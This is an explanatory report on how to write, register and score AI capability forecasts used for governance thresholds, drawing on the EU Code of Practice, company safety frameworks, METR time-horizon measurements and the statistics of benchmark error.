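# How to verify and report uncertainty in AI capability forecasts used for governance thresholds

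## Capability forecasts and the thresholds that rely on them

An AI capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, and it is most useful when expressed in probabilities. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 some model will be able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Companies and governments pair such forecasts with governance thresholds, which are levels of capability, risk or training compute at which a law or company policy calls for action, such as tighter security, a report to a regulator or a delayed release. If the forecast date for crossing a threshold is too late, safeguards will be unfinished when the dangerous capability arrives, and if it is too early, developers will pay for protection they do not yet need.

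For more than a century, meteorologists have checked their forecasts against the weather that followed, a practice they call verification. AI forecasters have much less evidence to check theirs against, because few models have crossed a threshold so far and companies run many of the relevant tests in private. Test results also depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

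### Thresholds of capability, risk and compute

Most company policies rely on capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists twelve developers with published policies and describes the thresholds as points where specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

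A complete risk threshold specifies both the size of a harm and its probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It specifies the size of the harm but not the probability. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, includes an example format that specifies both, pairing a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Filling in this format is hard because the developer has to estimate how many people will attempt misuse and how well the safeguards will hold, as well as what the model can do.

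Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply, because a developer can calculate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, before training starts. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the National Law Review reports, while the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter recalled that the EU threshold applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, and warned that it might soon no longer identify the right models. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption, itself a forecast, that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. Anyone who writes a compute threshold into law is forecasting what models trained with that much compute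 will be able to do and how many companies will build them.

Capability and risk thresholds need forecasts partly because safeguards take time to build. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, and it paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the stricter security controls. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to secure environments. The company had also halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was on hold. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform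 for sharing AI models, had contributed to the slowdown. The delay is therefore not an exact measure of the effect of lacking a forecast, but it gives a sense of how long such work takes when it starts late. Starting early also takes resources, and OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors.

Some safeguards take longer still. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal on 19 February 2026 of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. It finished on 6 October, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of its target date. A developer that starts a project of that length only after a positive test will have the capability without the safeguard for most of a year.

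Tests also lag behind models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and for further assessments of later versions if their capabilities have grown materially. Capability can rise between assessments, and the company may use a model internally before its first assessment.

### Measurement, nowcast and forecast

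People often confuse three kinds of claim about thresholds, even though different evidence is relevant to each: that a released model achieved a certain result, that an unreleased model has probably already crossed a threshold, and that some model will cross it by a given date.

A measurement is a particular model's result on particular tests. Other testers can show that it is wrong by repeating the test and getting a different result, finding errors in the scoring, or discovering that the answers were in the training data. They can also show that it was too low, because scores often rise with better elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or extra training. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. For the same reason, a failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks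 a capability than a passed test is that the model has it.

A nowcast is an estimate of a present quantity that nobody can observe directly. Outsiders have to nowcast whatever a company has not released. The company's staff are in a similar position while their testing is incomplete, as OpenAI's were with Astra in early August. Later evidence about the model as it was when the estimate was made can overturn a nowcast. In Astra's case, that evidence came within four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reports that after more evaluations the company believed the model did meet the Critical threshold.

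The August statement was cautious and led to action, but almost no later evidence could have shown it to be wrong. Even if later tests had shown Astra to be well short of the threshold, OpenAI still could not have ruled the capability out on 7 August. Later readers could have scored a stated probability, such as 70%. A finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), under the heading "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", is similarly hard to test. Fuller records of how fast Google's research was moving in the autumn of 2026 could contradict it, but only once someone has defined how much acceleration counts as significant.

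No test available today can settle a forecast of when a model will cross a threshold, because the crossing has not happened yet. If a forecaster says flatly that a model will cross by the end of 2027, and the year ends without a crossing, the forecast was wrong. If the forecaster gave a 70% chance, one miss proves little, and judging the forecaster takes a series of forecasts. Even a flat forecast needs to specify which event counts as the crossing. Astra acquired its cyber capability at some unknown point in training. On 7 August, OpenAI first said it could not exclude the capability, and on 1 September it said the capability was present. A forecast of "late August" would be early, late or about right depending on which event the forecaster meant.

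### The quantities in a forecast

Many forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. If the curve passes through 50% at tasks that take people four hours, the model's time horizon is four hours. A four-hour time horizon does not mean the model can work unsupervised for four hours, or that it is reliable on shorter tasks.

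The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the best time horizon rises from 4 hours to 16 hours in eight months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four months. In general, if a quantity grows from *a* to *b* over a period *t*, the doubling time is *t* × ln 2 / ln(*b*/*a*). If a policy sets a threshold at 64 hours, two more doublings remain, and the trend reaches the threshold in another eight months. With a doubling time of three months the wait is six months, and with one of six months it is a year. If the developer also has an unreleased model whose horizon is already 32 hours, a nowcast based on the released model is one doubling too low, which makes the forecast four months too late.

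A capability index is one score computed from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version (AECI). Forecasters like indices because single benchmarks saturate, meaning that strong models solve nearly every task and the benchmark no longer separates them. For example, model A might score 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model B, which nobody ran on the easy benchmark, scores 60% on the hard one. A statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model might put A at 140 and B at 150. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so a regulator can't infer what B can do from a score of 150 alone. Someone has to work out which score corresponds to the threshold, and they can get this wrong even when the index is sound.

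A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

A forecaster can express uncertainty about any of these quantities with a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for each possible outcome. For a crossing date, it might be 10% before July 2027, 40% in the second half of 2027, 40% in 2028, and 10% later or never. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. In this example, the 80% interval runs from the start of July 2027 to the end of 2028. The range of six months to a year in the doubling-time example lacks a stated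 probability that the crossing will fall inside it, so it is not yet a prediction interval. A confidence interval around a measured time horizon is not one either, because it describes uncertainty about today's measurement and leaves out whether the trend will last.

### The EU's requirement for timeline estimates

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the EU Code's safety and security chapter is the clearest official demand for forecasts of this kind. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among its signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

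Each signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks, the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. For most of these risks, the signatory defines tiers based on model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the signatory then estimates, for each risk, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. The signatory must justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

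Each company forecasts only when it will itself have the model, whether or not it releases it, so outsiders may not be able to tell when this has happened. Under the Code, signatories also commit to best efforts to gather information for these estimates after a model's release, and they reassess their frameworks at least once a year. Every update has a version number, a date and a changelog. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, receives the unredacted text within five business days. The public may get only a summary, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

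The measure contains no test of accuracy. A signatory need not say what evidence would show that a tier had been passed, attach a probability to its time range, or compare its last estimate with what happened. A range of "2027 to 2040" would seem to satisfy the wording if the company explained it. Elsewhere, the Code makes past accuracy one factor in setting a safety margin, and a recital states that the AI Office will treat what companies submit about future developments as subject to change. The yearly reassessments and dated versions should still, in time, give the AI Office a series of estimates from each company, which it could score if the tiers stay the same between versions.

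The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on how to make or check the estimates, although the Code's chairs had asked it to keep supplementing the Code with guidance. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that signatories and the AI Office met in July 2026 and discussed monitoring after release, clauses that let a company respond to less careful competitors, and copyright. It does not mention timelines. METR's (2025) template for companies drafting an EU framework does include a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

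### Company frameworks and American laws

The OpenAI framework also serves as the public summary of the company's EU framework. It contains no timeline estimates, though the version that goes to the AI Office may include them. Tier 3, the top cyber tier in the May 2026 text, is worded almost identically to the Critical threshold, which OpenAI now believes Astra meets. If Astra therefore meets Tier 3 too, OpenAI has no published cyber tier left to forecast and would have to define a new one before it could make a meaningful cyber estimate under the Code.

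Google DeepMind's framework gives no dates or probabilities either, but its procedure relies on a forecast. The company defines "critical capability levels" and sets "alert thresholds" below them, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. To set an alert threshold, the company has to assume how much capability will rise between assessments. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. Without a published figure for the expected rise, outsiders cannot check whether the assumption was right.

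California requires large frontier developers to define capability thresholds, but not to forecast when models will cross them. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must publish a framework describing how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the other main duties as a report before each new frontier model, catastrophic risk assessments for the state's emergency office, and reports of critical safety incidents. The list does not include dated forecasts. METR explains in its guide to the rules that a developer's commitments in its framework are legally binding, so a company that committed to publishing and scoring forecasts would presumably have to do so. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also directs the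 Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, in light of "recent evidence and developments".

New York's RAISE Act now follows California closely. The March 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers, $500 million a year, and left the core transparency duties largely intact, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and likewise appears not to require forecasts. But it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the department might be able to use that power to require them.

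## Writing a forecast that can later be checked

If New York or another government required capability forecasts, it would also have to tell companies how to write them, because nobody can score a vague forecast. Anthropic, for example, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimates the chance of this at around 6%, but only after defining "powerful AI" more precisely. Anthropic could reject that definition, which would leave no agreed way to judge whether the prediction came true. A forecaster can prevent this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, before anyone knows the outcome.

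### What the criteria should cover

A forecast needs a measurable quantity. "Strong cyber capability" is too vague, but the share of tasks a model solves in a named set of hacking exercises would work. The forecast should also name the test, its version and the method for scoring raw results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives to METR's fitted curve lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% from the same raw results. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Their estimates predicted held-out results better, so METR or others might have good reason to switch methods while a forecast is still open.

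Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on elicitation, which includes the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old system to 164 on the new one, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Some of this is chance, but o3 did score significantly better on the old system. For unclear cases, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, would let the AI spend about as much on computing as a human would charge for the same task.

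The forecaster also has to say which models count. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, covers only some public models. In August 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The best model METR has reported may therefore be weaker than the best public model, which may be weaker than what a company uses internally. The criteria should also specify whether the deadline applies to the release, the test or the publication, because a METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and a model released in late December may have no result until January.

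The probabilities should cover every possible outcome, including those the test cannot measure. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on its set of tasks are unreliable. A forecast using those tasks needs a single probability for "above 16 hours", because finer distinctions beyond that point can't be scored.

Ideally, the forecaster names in advance a judge with no stake in the result, who then applies the criteria. Cotra's predictions for 2026 include AI organising a child's birthday party. Where a proper test is too hard, Cotra will accept the judgement of friends who know current AI well. That is good enough for a personal forecast, but a company whose release schedule depends on the answer needs a more independent judge.

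Finally, the criteria should cover what happens if the tester changes or withdraws the test. In its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks it had specified for testing autonomy. In its public record of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) considers the new tests stronger but concedes that the old policy could be read as requiring an update first. Many forecasts also depend on a single tester. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compiled public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026 and found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time horizon work. If METR stopped publishing, forecasters could not settle their forecasts unless they had named a fallback.

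### Registration and later edits

A forecaster registers a forecast by depositing a dated copy where they cannot alter it. Cotra registered forecasts for 2025 in Sage's survey on 13 December 2024. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored roughly 24% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the previous best score was about 2%. The timestamp shows that Cotra made the FrontierMath forecast before this announcement. A company that wants to keep a forecast confidential can deposit it with a regulator or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that no longer matches if anyone changes a word.

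Registration should include the starting data. Cotra forecast that the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, by multiplying Sage's 2024 figure of about $4.5 billion. Sage later put the outcome at $30.5 billion, far above the forecast. But a friend of Cotra's who looked into the 2024 figure thought it should have been about $6.4 billion, and the same multiplication would then have given about $24 billion. Because the baseline is disputed, it is unclear how much of the error came from Cotra's forecasting and how much from the starting data.

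Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but keep the old ones on record and give the date and reason for each change. Otherwise, they could quietly replace their misses, and readers would see only the latest version. The reason matters because a forecast can change because the measurement changed, even if AI did not. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters revised their median dates for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers, making them over a year earlier. Their reasons include both a change in measurement (a new version of METR's time horizons) and new evidence about AI (newly tested models).

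Testers also need logs. METR keeps a dated log on its results page, and the entry for 3 March 2026 says that METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected the measurements. The resolution criteria should specify whether the first published figure or the corrected one counts.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for AI that automates research. The company revised the threshold's wording twice within five months, and each revision changed the event that someone forecasting the crossing date would be predicting.

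Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These differ because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) uses progress in "aggregate capabilities" as its measure and sets a threshold that can be crossed in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial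 part of the doubling and that the trend, if it continues, could lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new baseline was harder to check. People can study what happened from 2018 to 2024, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress today without AI's help. The word "expect" also made a forecast part of the threshold, so Anthropic's own prediction can now be enough to cross it.

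Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change this threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, added another baseline. Progress must now be double both the expected rate without AI and the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions, over at least three model generations. Continued progress along the trend must also seem "likely to" lead to greater acceleration, whereas the earlier wording required only that it "could".

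Suppose a capability index rose by 15 points a year at its fastest in the past, and that it now rises by 15 with AI's help but would rise by only 7 without it. Under the April wording, the rate has more than doubled, so Anthropic has crossed the threshold if the other conditions hold. Under the July wording, the index would have to rise by 30 points a year, so Anthropic has not crossed it. Anthropic made the change for this kind of case, reasoning that if total progress is constant or slowing, the trend may continue without accelerating. That reason is sensible, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. A forecaster who in May gave a 50% chance of a crossing by December was predicting an easier event than a crossing under the July wording, so the forecast has to name version 3.3 or include its text.

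Anthropic illustrates "double" the rate of progress with effective compute, which combines growth in computing with growth in algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of each unit of computing). If each grows threefold in a year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the multiplier from 9 to 18 would make progress only about 30% faster, because ln 18 / ln 9 is about 1.3.

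The illustration also shows why it can be hard to attribute the doubling to AI. If computing still grows threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold to reach 81, which is three years of normal efficiency gains in one. If computing and efficiency instead both grow ninefold, the total is also 81, but half of the acceleration comes from extra computing, which Anthropic counts as a factor other than automation. In that case, readers could reasonably disagree on whether the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI.

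Several other points remain open to interpretation:

- Anthropic does not name the measure of aggregate capabilities. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, progress could double on one index and not on another.
- It is unclear what counts as a model generation, or as a "significant" AI contribution in the earlier period used for comparison.
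- The minimum of three generations applies to the earlier period. Anthropic does not specify how long the doubled rate has to last.
- Nor does it specify how probable a doubling must be, or how soon it must come, before Anthropic "expects" it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on its risk reports, which discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds. Both have a stake in the answer, since crossing a threshold obliges the company to get a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report. This conflict of interest became pressing in November 2026, when METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

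Anthropic has argued since 2024 against fixing its tests in advance, because predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests change often. That is a good reason to use the latest evidence to decide when safeguards are due. But the company could register a narrower forecast alongside the threshold, such as a 60% chance that a named version of its internal index will rise at least twice as much in 2027 as in its fastest earlier year. Staff could act on their full judgement, and outsiders could later check the forecast. Anthropic already handles revisions well, publishing each new version by its effective date with a log of the changes.

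### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December. The median was 24 hours, and the 20th percentile was 15 hours. At the 80th percentile, Cotra expected the horizon to be too long for METR to measure accurately, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality. Cotra clearly specified the quantity, source and deadline, but the top of the range is unclear because no published figure can establish the true horizon. Cotra also noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that these would change the mix of tasks, but set no rule for handling the change.

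In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year on the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite, "if we could measure this", but doubted that METR could build comparable tasks that were hard enough.

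*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Whether each forecast is judged correct depends on whether those tasks count and how METR computes the horizon. Suppose the longest time horizon METR reports on the new tasks by the end of the year is 27 hours. The 35% reduction from other curves would lower that to about 18 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, which would give 35 to 40 hours. The last three rows of the table all start from the supposed 27 hours, so they are only illustrations.

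| What counts | Longest time horizon | January median of 24 hours | March guess of over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier tasks | Unreliable above 16 hours | No verdict | No verdict |
| METR's November tasks | 27 hours (supposed) | Slightly low | Far too high |
| November tasks, different curve | About 18 hours | Too high | Far too high |
| November tasks, with failed human attempts | About 35 to 40 hours | Too low | Far too high |

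The January forecast refers to the longest horizon METR has reported and anticipates new tasks, so a figure from the November tasks seems fairest to use. If that figure were 27 hours, the forecast Cotra disowned in March would have done well, and the revision would have done badly. But Cotra could answer that the March guess was about tasks like the old ones. As Newsroom America notes, METR's update also added more open-ended tasks, so the new mix may be harder for AI even when the tasks take humans the same amount of time.

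### Linking an old test to a new one

One way to carry a forecast across a change of test is to convert the scores. Testers run the same models on both versions and fit a line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

Here g is the scale on which the analyst compares the scores. Time horizons grow by doubling, so g is usually a logarithm. If β is 1, every time horizon changes by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. If β is above 1, the new version stretches the differences between weak and strong models, and progress looks faster.

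Two weeks after Cotra's January forecast, METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, which dropped 15 of the original 170 tasks, added 73 and edited 53. The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For a threshold four doublings away, that makes the forecast date 136 days earlier, even though the models are the same.

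Costa fitted the line to seven models that METR had measured under both versions. The slope β was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), which suggests that the new version stretches the scale. But seven models is a small sample, and the two GPT-4 models strongly influence the slope because they sit far below the rest. Fitting the same line to the seven pairs METR published in January gives a slope of 1.26 with the GPT-4 models and 1.03, or almost no stretching, without them. Costa tested the result by leaving out one model at a time, which cannot show the effect of removing both GPT-4 models.

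Including or excluding the GPT-4 pair makes a large difference to a forecast like Cotra's. With all seven pairs, 24 hours on version 1.0 converts to about 55 hours on version 1.1. Without the GPT-4 pair, it converts to about 32 hours. Both figures are extrapolations, since the strongest model in the comparison had a time horizon of only about five hours. Costa also acknowledges that the method treats the old scores as exact, although the old confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

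Costa's other example uses six models to compare MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope is 1.31 on plain percentages and 0.98 on a logit scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives more weight to gains near 100%. The logit result looks like a uniform shift, but with six models Costa could reliably detect only a departure of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 models tested on both versions for MMLU and 31 for METR's time horizons. METR could re-estimate only 14 of 33 models for version 1.1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the older ones. Costa worked alone and hand-picked the sample, so the exact slopes deserve little weight, but the warning about small samples is sound and the GPT-4 pair strengthens it.

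A forecaster who relies on a statistical link between the old and new versions of a test should add the link's error to the prediction interval. Registering separate probabilities for the old version and any successor is safer, as is asking the tester to keep running the old tasks until the deadline. Cancelling forecasts when the test changes can bias the record, because testers often replace a test that models have outgrown, and models outgrow tests soonest when progress is fast. Cancellation would then remove the forecasts that underestimated progress. If the old test can show only that a model is above its ceiling, the judge should record that as the outcome and score the probability the forecaster gave it.

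## Checking the measurements behind a forecast

Even a forecast with clear resolution criteria will be wrong if the scores behind it are wrong. In the earlier example, the best time horizon rose from 4 hours to 16 in eight months, and at that rate it would reach the 64-hour threshold in another eight. If both measurements are 1.4 times the true value, the doubling time is still four months, but the crossing is about ten months away. If only the latest measurement is inflated, the true latest horizon is 11.4 hours, the doubling time is 5.3 months, and the crossing is 13 months away. Forecasters need to know the likely size and direction of each error, and whether it affects old and new models equally.

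### The error on a pass rate

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 hacking exercises, a pass rate of 60%. Another 200 exercises of the same kind would give a slightly different rate, and the standard error measures how much the rate would typically vary. For *n* independent tasks and a pass rate of *p*, it is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 60% on 200 test items, the standard error is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either side of the score, from 53% to 67%. If a policy required safeguards at 70%, the developer would conclude that the model was below that level.

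But suppose the 200 exercises come in 40 clusters of five, and the exercises in each cluster use the same piece of vulnerable software. A model will then tend to solve all five or fail all five, depending on how well it can work with that software. This clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 exercises carry as much information as about 67 independent ones. The standard error rises to 6.0 points, and the interval now runs from 48% to 72%, so the developer can no longer rule out 70%.

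When clusters differ in size, testers can calculate the standard error directly from the results:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (*s* − *s̄*))²)

Here *s* is the score on one task and *s̄* is the average score. The tester adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction make the standard error larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the clustered standard error was more than three times the simple one on some popular tests.

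Testers often run each task several times because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. Extra runs reduce only the error that comes from this variation. For *K* runs of each of *n* independent tasks, the variance of the pass rate is (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*, where *B* is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. In the example, *B* might be 0.16 and *W* 0.08. Running each task eight times instead of once would then reduce *W*/*K* from 0.08 to 0.01 and leave *B* unchanged.

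| Calculation for a 60% pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent tasks, one run each | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |
| 40 clusters of five tasks, one run each | 6.0 points | 48% to 72% |
| 40 clusters of five tasks, eight runs each | 5.7 points | 49% to 71% |
| 1,600 runs wrongly counted as 1,600 independent tasks | 1.2 points | 58% to 62% |

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the model either solved the task every time or failed every time. Under a standard fit that treats runs as independent, the expected share would be about 60%. Because repeated runs so often give the same result, a tester with money to spare should usually spend it on new kinds of task before buying more runs of the old ones.

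Two models can be compared more precisely if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose a second model solves 132 of the 200 exercises, including 24 that the first model failed, and fails 12 that the first model solved. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the six-point difference has a standard error of 4.8 points. If the tester averages the task-by-task differences instead, the standard error is 3.0 points, because the difference is zero on every task that both models solved or both failed. Clustering can increase this error. If the differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 4.0 points and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14, so the second model may be no better.

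METR allows for both clusters of related tasks and repeated runs in its intervals for time horizons. It has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 related tasks, and typically runs each task eight times. To calculate an interval, it uses a bootstrap. It draws a random set of families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval, which often runs from half the estimate to double it.

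### When a model nears the top of a test

Intervals become much wider as a test runs out of hard tasks. If one model solves 194 of 200 tasks and another solves 198, the comparison depends on a handful of tasks, some of which may be faulty. Time horizons have the same problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to measure the original time horizon mostly took human contractors eight hours or less.

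When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 that month, Cotra reports, only 19 tasks had estimated human times above eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. It never solved the other five, but five tasks are very little evidence about the limit of its ability, so the interval around METR's 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster who starts from the bottom will predict a threshold crossing almost 15 months later than one who starts from the top.

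The shape of the curve also matters more near the top. METR's formula for the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is equivalent to:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To see how easy tasks affected the result, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, to more than two hours.

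In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had a similar effect. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Having too few tasks of a certain length can also lower a horizon estimate. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but according to the post, that range probably held only six samples, mostly hacking competitions.

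METR's checks on Opus 4.6 give a sense of how much reasonable choices can change a result near the ceiling:

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | About 9 h |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for human times | 5 h 20 min |

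All of these figures lie within METR's interval, though the last one barely does. But they are all below the published figure, so a forecaster can't assume that the errors cancel out. The interval mainly reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or uncertainty about the curve, so a prediction interval built on it needs to be wider.

### METR's update of November 2026

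Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks to deal with the ceiling. On the new tasks whose answers testers can check, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, the same figure assumed in the example of Cotra's forecast. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

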